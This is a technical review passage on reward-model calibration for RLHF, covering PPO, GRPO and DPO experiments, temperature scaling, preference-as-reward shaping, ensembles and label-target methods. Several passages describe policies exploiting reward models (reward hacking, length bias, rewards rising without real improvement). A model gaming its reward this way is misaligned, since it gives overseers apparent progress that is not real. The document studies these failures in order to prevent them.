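If the difference is real, better ranking could explain it. When only one of the eight answers to a problem was correct, FuturixAI's judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge. In 57% of the groups of eight, the answers were all correct or all wrong, so neither judge could give the policy much useful information.

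Part of the ordinary judge's ECE may have had no effect on training, because GRPO cancels any shortfall in reward that all the answers to a problem share. The judge's average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's true accuracy, which accounts for most of its ECE of 0.141. But a shortfall on correct answers alone doesn't cancel, because it narrows their margin over wrong ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that the ordinary judge undervalued correct answers about twice as much as FuturixAI's judge did.

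A second experiment used only the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. FuturixAI's judge was overconfident on these, giving answers an average 28% probability of being correct when 17% were. After 50 steps, the policy trained with the judge scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key. That difference wasn't significant either. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute it to the judge's overconfidence. They also note that the judge gave correct answers an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0.

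Those averages can't be the judge's probabilities, though. With 17% of answers correct, the overall average would be 0.17 · 0.73 + 0.83 · 0.41 = 0.46, not 0.28. The reward in this experiment also gave partial credit for the steps before an answer's first mistake, which raises the reward for wrong answers by design. Some of the narrow margin therefore comes from partial credit rather than overconfidence.

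### Correcting one error in PPO

Leng and colleagues ran PPO with reward models trained on preference pairs. They tried two ways to reduce the reward models' bias towards answers that state high confidence, and measured whether the resulting policies stated their confidence more accurately.

The first remedy, PPO-M, changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues took an existing reward model and trained it further on copies of chosen and rejected responses with high or low confidence statements attached. The loss for each pair is

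−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)),

so high confidence should raise the score of a good response and lower the score of a bad one.

Before this training, a reward model based on Llama 3 gave the high-confidence copy the higher score for 94% of rejected responses. Afterward, it did so for 38%. The share also fell for chosen responses, from 97% to 64%, even though the loss rewarded high confidence there. The model had partly learned to score confidence lower in general. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed, from 83% to 82%.

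The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement from the response, scores the rest, and compares this score r₀ with a running average m of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

r₀ + 2 · (r₀ − m) · (s − 0.5) = m + 2s · (r₀ − m).

Suppose the running average is 1. A response with a score of 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if it states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. A response with a score of 0 gets −0.8 if it states 90% confidence and 0.8 if it states 10%.

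This formula is linear in the stated confidence, s, so the highest reward always comes from stating either 0% or 100%, even if the policy is right 70% of the time. It also compares scores across prompts, although each prompt's scores include a constant that has no reliable meaning. If a reward model scores every answer to tax questions highly, PPO-C rewards confidence in bad tax answers too.

Leng and colleagues tested the policies on six question-answering datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 12 tests. ECE here measures the gap between a policy's stated confidence and its accuracy, and the table shows its average over the 12 tests. MT-Bench measures general quality on 80 conversation questions, with scores up to 10.

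| Policy | ECE, Llama 3 8B | ECE, Mistral 7B | MT-Bench, Llama | MT-Bench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.387 | 0.369 | 7.34 | 7.65 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.355 | 0.369 | 8.00 | 7.84 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.403 | 0.373 | 7.81 | 7.83 |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.299 | 8.05 | 7.95 |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.324 | 7.87 | 7.92 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results don't show this on average. This is probably because the training prompts in those runs didn't request the policy's confidence, so the reward model's preference for high confidence had little effect. In the third row, where a quarter of the single-turn training prompts requested confidence and the reward model was still the original one, ECE rose by about five points for Llama and hardly at all for Mistral.

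The fairest comparison for PPO-M is this third row, because both used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. ECE was lower with PPO-M by about nine points for Llama and seven for Mistral. This is good evidence that PPO can pass an error in the reward model on to the policy, and that correcting the reward model reduces the policy's error. But it covers only one trait and doesn't show what happens when all the score gaps are too large.

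The lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean the policies became better at recognizing their own mistakes. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, PPO-C cut the Llama policy's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. But the AUC, here the chance that a correct answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, stayed at 0.58, so the policy probably just stated lower confidence overall. The MT-Bench scores also give little reason to think either remedy improved responses in general, since most differ from ordinary PPO's by around 0.1.

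### Does accuracy predict the result better?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained language models with different reward models, had people vote on the results in Chatbot Arena, and looked for measures of the reward models that predicted the votes. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes better than the measures based on confidence did.

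This result is only weak evidence against calibration, because the training method could hardly have shown a benefit. The training runs used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without PPO. In ordinary DPO, a reward model affects training only by determining which response is marked as chosen, so doubling its score gaps would leave the trained policy the same.

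Their confidence measures also differ from those in a calibration check because they test how reliably a reward model ranks 20 language models and whether it is overconfident in that ranking. A reward model could do well on this and still give badly miscalibrated preference probabilities for individual pairs of responses, because many small errors can average out over thousands of votes.

Accuracy isn't a reliable way to choose a reward model either. Among the best reward models, Frick and colleagues found that higher scores on RewardBench, an older accuracy benchmark, were associated with worse policies. One possible reason is that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to a policy's likely responses, as Razin and colleagues predict. They also prove that the same reward model can give widely varying scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's,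 so the best reward model depends on the policy at the start of training. Comparisons of reward models on a single policy, like those for coding and mathematics, may therefore give different results on another policy.

### Changing the scores but not the ranking

Isolating the effect of calibration would require two rewards that order every pair of responses the same way but differ in the size of the score gaps. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) comes close to this comparison. People use rating scales differently. For example, one rater gives most responses between 40 and 60, while another uses the whole range from 0 to 100. Raj fits a slope and an offset for each rater to convert the reward model's score to that rater's scale. Because some raters supply few ratings, the method moves each rater's slope and offset towards the average across all raters, moving the least certain estimates furthest.

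A positive slope and an offset can't change the order of two responses for the same rater. On PRISM, a dataset with ratings from about 1,400 people, pair accuracy was 68.3% with either individual or average slopes, but log loss on held-out pairs was 5.7% lower with individual slopes.

Raj also reports PPO results with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0 with uncorrected scores, but not with corrected ones. The reward from a separate judge differed by 2.16 between the two conditions, and the 95% interval excluded zero.

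This is the most direct evidence that the size of the scores matters in PPO, but the uncorrected run may only have needed a larger KL penalty. For any one rater's prompts, the offset cancels and the slope has the same effect as changing β. Repeating the uncorrected run with several values of β would show whether the correction did anything more than a larger penalty would. The outcome also depends on a judge's scores rather than people's choices.

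*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) trained 16 language models to write faster programs, using eight linear corrections to the measured running times under each of two reward schemes. The choice of correction made almost no difference during training. However, both schemes ranked the programs before assigning rewards, which probably removed much of the correction's effect. The corrections also applied to running times rather than preference probabilities.

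*DDO-RM* (2026) proposes a training method that uses the reward values and not just their order, and says that a complete study should test robustness to noise, scaling and miscalibration. For PPO, a suitable experiment would start with one well-calibrated reward model and change its scores with fixed formulas. The reward model wouldn't need retraining, so differences in its training data couldn't confound the results.

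| Version of the scores | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Unchanged | The baseline |
| 2. All gaps 1.8 times larger, same β | Does a uniform error matter? |
| 3. All gaps 1.8 times larger, β also 1.8 times larger | Does adjusting β remove the effect? |
| 4. Gaps 1.8 times larger on half the types of prompt and 1.8 times smaller on the others | Do errors between prompts matter? |
| 5. Gaps doubled only above each prompt's median score | Do errors at high scores matter? |
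| 6. Random noise added to each response's score, and all scores then rescaled to a calibration slope of 1 | How much does worse ranking matter? |

The first five versions all rank any two responses to the same prompt in the same order, including responses that the policy learns to write later, so they would be equally accurate throughout training. Version 6 adds noise that makes the ranking worse but keeps the average size of the gaps between scores right. The noise must be a fixed function of the response's text, so that a response always gets the same score.

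Normalizing the scores before the PPO code subtracts the penalty would spoil the comparison, because it would make versions 1 and 2 identical. The formulas should stretch the scores around the median score of the reference policy's responses to each prompt, since multiplying the raw scores would also enlarge the differences between prompts and add noise. Any other constants in score units need adjusting too. Version 3 then serves as a check on the code, because its policy should match version 1's apart from chance.

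Human raters should compare the trained policies' responses with the baseline's, both after the same number of updates and at the same KL divergence. If version 2 loses only in the first comparison, its policy has mainly moved too far from the starting policy. If version 4 or 5 also loses in the second, the error has changed what the policy learned or distributed the KL divergence poorly across prompts. Each comparison needs about 780 human choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55 to 45. The choices should cover several training runs per version and, ideally, two different starting policies.

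## Correcting a miscalibrated reward model

Most methods for correcting calibration come from classification, where the probability is the final output. PPO trains on scores, so a correction affects the policy only if it changes the rewards or the advantages. Some corrections that produce an excellent reliability diagram can't be converted into scores.

### One temperature for a uniform error

If a single slope explains the deviations, temperature scaling is enough. We divide every score by a constant T, which leaves the rankings unchanged. T is the reciprocal of the calibration slope, so in the 2,000-pair example, where the slope was 0.55, T is about 1.8. The usual way to choose T is to minimise the log loss on held-out pairs. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which concerns models that score each step of a solution, mentions the Brier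 score as an alternative.

For PPO, dividing the scores by a temperature of 1.8 has the same effect as multiplying β by 1.8. The temperature therefore adds little if the pipeline standardises the scores before subtracting the penalty, or if the team has tuned β on human ratings. A team that rescales the scores but keeps the tuned β corrects the same error twice. The temperature is still useful for predicting win rates from score gaps.

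Li and colleagues fitted a temperature to language models that judge two responses at once. This lowered the ECE from 0.129 to 0.083 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.210 to 0.153 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and barely changed how often the judges agreed with the majority label. More than half of the error remained for both models, so the scale of the logits was only one of the problems.

### Why a curved correction gives PPO no score

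When the points in the reliability diagram curve away from a line, a more flexible correction fits them better. For pairs, Platt scaling reduces to the calibration slope, so it can't fit the curve. Platt scaling is more useful when people have labelled single responses as good or bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes fitting σ(a·r + b) to such labels, where b sets the absolute level, which training on pairs doesn't determine. If PPO uses a·r + b as its reward, b drops out of the expected gradient, but b does affect the gradient if the reward is the probability σ(a·r + b).

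Isotonic regression assumes only that agreement never falls as the gap grows. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. In the 2,000-pair example, observed agreement rises from 53% to 82% over the five bins, so isotonic regression on the bins would not change those values. If agreement in the third bin had been 58% instead of 66%, the method would have merged that bin with the second and given both their weighted average, (450 · 60 + 400 · 58)/850 ≈ 59%.

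The fitted curve gives a calibrated probability for every gap d. The log odds of that probability are the corrected gap, h(d). PPO needs one score per response, so to use the corrected gaps in PPO we would need new scores s with s(A) − s(B) = h(r(A) − r(B)) for every pair of responses A and B. We can derive in three lines when such scores exist.

1. Let u = r(A) − r(B) and v = r(B) − r(C), so that r(A) − r(C) = u + v.
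2. Gaps between the new scores must add up too, so h(u + v) = h(u) + h(v).
3. If this holds for all u and v, and h never decreases, then h(d) = a·d for some constant a.

The last step follows because line 2 fixes h at every fraction of a given gap and h never decreases, so its values between those fractions are fixed too. A temperature is therefore the only correction of gaps that also yields scores for all pairs.

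Suppose the curve turns a gap of 1 into 0.9 and a gap of 2 into 1.4, and three responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The corrected gaps are 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C, and 1.4 for A over C. But the gap for A over C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.8, so no three scores can produce all three gaps.

We can transform the scores themselves instead of the gaps between them, replacing r with an increasing function f(r). This helps if the reward model is overconfident only among high-scoring responses, since f can rise more slowly there without changing any ranking. Raw scores are hard to compare across prompts, so we should first subtract the score of some standard response to the same prompt.

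### Rewarding the probability of beating a reference response

The conflict disappears if every response faces the same opponent. We choose one reference response per prompt, for example a sample from the reference policy, and use the reward

g(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where g is the calibrated curve. Each response now has only one gap that matters, so g can have any shape.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a reward of this form called Preference as Reward (PAR), with the plain logistic function as g. They found that one reference response per prompt was enough. They also report that the reward model's preference probabilities matched the policy's win rate, as judged by a language model, well until the policy began to exploit the reward model. PAR doesn't correct an overconfident reward model, though. To correct one with a slope of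 0.55, we would use σ(0.55·d) instead of σ(d).

Differences in this reward no longer correctly predict which of two policy responses people prefer, or how often. If C is the reference in the example above, the log odds of beating it are 1.4 for A and 0.9 for B. The difference of 0.5 would imply that 62% of people prefer A to B, but the calibrated figure is 71%.

The PAR reward also flattens out as the policy improves. Raising the gap between a response's score and the reference response's score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds 0.03. Switching to a stronger reference response restores the difference but changes the reward mid-run. An isotonic curve separates responses even less well because all responses on the same step of the curve get the same reward, so a smooth curve suits PPO better.

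β needs retuning as well. The logistic function is never steeper than ¼, so an unchanged β is at least four times as strong relative to the score gaps. At a gap of 3 it is 22 times as strong.

### Bounded rewards have a different goal

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses log σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, which has an upper limit of zero. In the paper, a response is good if people would prefer it to the reference response, and the goal is a policy that multiplies each response's original probability by P(good)^(1/β). The optimal policy multiplies it by e^(reward/β), so the reward has to be log P(good), where P(good) is σ(r − r_ref).

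With raw scores, the optimal policy weights responses by their odds of beating the reference response instead of their probability of beating it. Suppose two responses would beat it 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, optimising raw scores multiplies the probability of the better response relative to the other by 10, while optimising the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the difference between two such responses, and that a learned reward model probably can't measure it. This is a reasonable argument for maximising the transformed scores, but the transformation doesn't correct miscalibrated probabilities.

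Bounded rewards limit the damage from errors at high scores, but they can still reward an error more than a real improvement. If a response scores the same as the reference, a glitch that adds 5 points increases the reward 5 times as much as a real improvement worth 1 point when raw scores are used, 1.8 times as much with the log-sigmoid, and 2.1 times as much with PAR.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reference score for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt, and for harmlessness it was the score of a stock refusal. They repeated the training with many values of β. At every KL distance, two separate model judges preferred the policies trained on transformed scores. These policies also used lists and advice to consult a professional less often. A larger effective β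 can't explain the preference, because the comparison holds the KL divergence fixed. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as we would expect from subtracting a constant, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse.

Fu and colleagues compared several methods using PPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table gives win rates against the starting policy after one epoch, adjusted for length, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

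| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged scores | 0.1% |
| Scores standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Scores clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (min-max) | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Min-max rescaling is linear, so at any moment it affects the policy only in the way a change in β would. It came within four points of PAR, which suggests that much of PAR's advantage over the unchanged scores came from weakening the reward relative to the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues also improved the run with unchanged scores by raising β from 0.01 to 0.1. They attribute PAR's benefit mainly to a more stable value network, and found a smaller benefit under GRPO, which has no value network. But GRPO also normalizes the rewards, so a smaller benefit would be expected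 under either explanation.

### Errors tied to a domain, a trait or a source

When slopes differ between types of prompt, each type can have its own temperature. This avoids the additivity problem because all responses to a prompt share the same temperature. If the slopes were 0.9 on programming and 0.4 on stories, we would divide programming scores by 1.1 and story scores by 2.5.

A correction fitted in one domain can worsen calibration in another. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a two-parameter Platt correction to mathematics answers and applied it to four other kinds of question. The ECE fell in all four for their company's judge but rose in all four for the ordinary judge, for example from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction-following. On programming problems, their company's judge still had an ECE of 0.142 with the mathematics correction, and refitting the correction on 100 labelled programming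 answers reduced it to 0.090. These figures concern correctness rather than preference, but a few hundred labels per domain seems a sensible number for preferences too.

A bias towards long responses calls for a term that can be part of a score. A fixed bonus for whichever response is longer can't be, since the longest of three responses would have to beat the shortest by two bonuses. A function of length can. We fit

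σ(a · (difference in score) − c · (difference in log length))

to the human choices and use a·r − c·log(length) as the new score. If c is 0.3, doubling the length costs 0.2 points. Since c comes from people's choices, the formula removes only the reward for length that people don't share, at least for responses like those in the data. The corrected score reaches PPO directly and can change rankings.

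Removing a trait from the reward model doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid it. Fu and colleagues also tested ODIN, which trains one output to capture the effect of length and uses a second as the reward. The resulting policy wrote responses about four times as long as the starting policy's and won no comparisons.

*CHARM* corrects a reward model's bias towards a particular language model by adding an offset to the scores of that model's responses, so that its average predicted win rate matches the one implied by Elo ratings. If the reward model predicts a win rate of 78% where the ratings imply 40%, and the score gap between the two models' responses is the same for every prompt, the offset is −1.7. The offset alone would not affect PPO, because the policy writes every response, so every reward would shift by the same constant, which cancels. *CHARM* therefore uses the shifted scores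 to relabel 20,000 pairs and trains the reward model further on them.

Retraining raised the most biased reward model's accuracy on chat questions in the RM-Bench benchmark from 68.7% to 73.9%, while a control trained on the original labels reached 68.9%. The least biased model gained almost nothing. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained by DPO with the corrected model also improved by 2.4 points on an instruction-following test. *CHARM* doesn't test PPO. The new labels always favour the response with the higher shifted score, so they contain no disagreement to keep the score gaps small, and the calibration slope needs another check after retraining.

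If the slope in some group is near zero, rescaling won't help because the scores there contain no useful ranking. The only real remedy is to collect new human labels from that group.

### Errors that appear as the policy moves

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that a correction fitted to an earlier checkpoint becomes invalid as the policy's responses change. We can refit the temperature T on fresh labels at each checkpoint. If the slope falls from 0.95 to 0.65, T rises from 1.05 to 1.54, which has the same effect as raising β by about half. But changing the temperature can't remove a bonus that all the policy's responses get for the same overrated feature. To remove it, we have to train the reward model on comparisons between those responses and others that lack the feature.

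Ensembles use several reward models to reduce errors peculiar to one of them. If three models give a pair gaps of 3, 1 and −1, the average is 1, so disagreement shrinks the reward automatically. WARM, a variant that takes less compute, averages the models' weights and runs only the resulting model. In a PPO comparison by Fu and colleagues, WARM reached a win rate of 60.7%, against 0.1% for a single reward model. They also note that correlated errors can persist in ensembles.

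Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a method called UARM, which estimates uncertainty with a single model. The model predicts a range for the human rating of each response. Pan and colleagues then use held-out ratings to set the width so that about 90% of ratings fall inside, a technique called conformal prediction. During GRPO, responses with wide ranges get less weight:

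A_i = S/(S + N_i) · (r_i − mean(r))/√S.

N_i is the noise variance implied by the width of response i's range, and S is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses whose scores average 9. A short, useful answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20, so ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −0.15 and +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 4 for each of the others, S is 16 and the padded answer's advantage falls to 0.38. The useful answer's advantage gets slightly worse, at −0.20, because the padded answer still pulls up the mean and the weights can shrink an advantage but can't correct its sign.

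The formula for converting width to noise also contains an error. It divides the full width of the range, rather than half the width, by a normal quantile, which makes the noise variance four times too large under the paper's assumption of normal errors.

On fixed datasets, the ranges help identify reliable scores. For the half of HelpSteer's test responses with the narrowest ranges, the predictions explained 54% of the variance in ratings, compared with 36% for a random half without uncertainty estimates and 40% for an ensemble. The best competing method reached 53%. Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they test only rating predictions and leave broader tests of online training to future work. They warn that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the data used to set them.

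### Changing how the reward model learns

If several people labelled each pair, the share of votes can replace the single winner as the target. For a share t and a gap d, the loss is

−t · log σ(d) − (1 − t) · log(1 − σ(d)),

which is lowest at d = log(t/(1 − t)). A pair with seven votes out of ten has an ideal gap of 0.85, so the network no longer gains by widening the gap indefinitely. This acts on the cause of overconfidence, and the resulting scores go straight into PPO. With few raters, a unanimous vote still asks for an infinite gap.

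Label smoothing needs no extra votes. It replaces every target of 1 with a fixed number such as 0.9. A target of 0.9 has the same effect on the average loss as swapping 10% of the labels, so where the true preference probability is 95%, the reward model is trained towards 86%. This can offset overfitting, but it makes a reward model that was already calibrated underconfident. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that temperature scaling is often more effective than label smoothing and related methods.

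Uniform targets also shrink gaps more than varied targets with the same average. Targets of 95% and 65% have ideal gaps of 2.94 and 0.62, which average 1.78, while two targets of 80% give 1.39. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) observed this in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, using small reward models trained on about 100,000 pairs. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, uniform targets reduced the average gap to 83% of its size under hard labels, and targets specific to each pair reduced it to 90%. When those targets were shuffled among the pairs, the figure was 82%. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point, so anyone who changes the targets should retune β even if accuracy looks the same. The targets came from a statistical model rather than from votes. A larger gap also isn't necessarily better calibrated.

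Li and colleagues compared two ways to use 50,000 labels to train a judge. Fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each gave an ECE of 0.097 and 83% agreement with the majority. Reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each, using a reward based on the Brier score, gave an ECE of 0.088 and 87% agreement. The training methods differed too, so the allocation of labels may not explain the whole difference. The labels also came from a Gemini model playing random personas, not from people. The judge takes two responses as input, so PPO would have to use it with a fixed reference response.

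A distributional reward model predicts a probability for each possible rating of a response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* computes the probability that response A is preferred to response B as the chance that A's rating is higher, and shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case with one fixed shape of distribution. The paper suggests treating a wide distribution as a sign of uncertainty. However, the training loss always favours moving the chosen response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom, so single labels can produce overconfidence here too. The formula also counts a tie as zero. If two responses each have an even chance of a 6 or a 7, it gives A a 25% chance of winning, and a calibration check should add half of the 50% chance of a tie, for a total of 50%. The paper reports gains in accuracy, but these don't show whether the probabilities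 are calibrated. PPO would still need a single number such as the mean rating, so the distribution's width affects the policy only if the trainer builds it into the reward.

Halpern and colleagues instead use a set of reward models to represent disagreement between people. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of models that score the first response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. A small set can come close to this. If we could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would keep the typical error within 10 percentage points. In practice, they added one model at a time to reduce the remaining error, and their sets had a lower error than the best possible single model that always picks one response over the other.

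Each reward model in the set trains its own policy, so 25 models require 25 training runs. Averaging the models into one reward loses the calibration. The definition of calibration also uses only the order of the scores, so a set can be perfectly calibrated even if the gaps between scores are ten times too large in every model. Each run therefore needs its own β.

### From symptom to remedy

| What the check shows | Likely cause | Effect on PPO | Remedy |
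|---|---|---|---|
| Slope below 1, points on a straight line in log odds | Overfitting, or training on majority or filtered labels | Policy moves too far for the chosen β | Divide scores by 1/slope, or raise β |
| Slope above 1 | Noisy or smoothed training labels, or majority votes in the test | Policy moves too little | Check the test labels first, then enlarge the scores or lower β |
| Curved reliability diagram | Margin in the loss, or raters with different standards | Small and large gaps have the wrong relative weight | Reward a calibrated probability against a reference response, or retrain |
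| Different slopes for different types of prompt | Uneven training data | Policy moves too far on some prompts and too little on others | One temperature per type |
| People choose long responses, or those with some other trait, less often than predicted | The reward model overrates the trait | Policy adopts the trait | Subtract a fitted term for the trait, or retrain on pairs that isolate it |
| Good calibration on old responses, but too high a predicted win rate for the policy | Responses unlike the training data | Reward rises without real improvement | Stop, label the policy's responses and retrain |
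| Slope near zero on the policy's responses | The reward model can't rank them | Updates follow noise | New labels and retraining |
| Correct bin averages, but wrong vote shares on individual pairs | The reward model misses differences between pairs | Some advantages have the wrong sign | Train on vote shares and more varied pairs |
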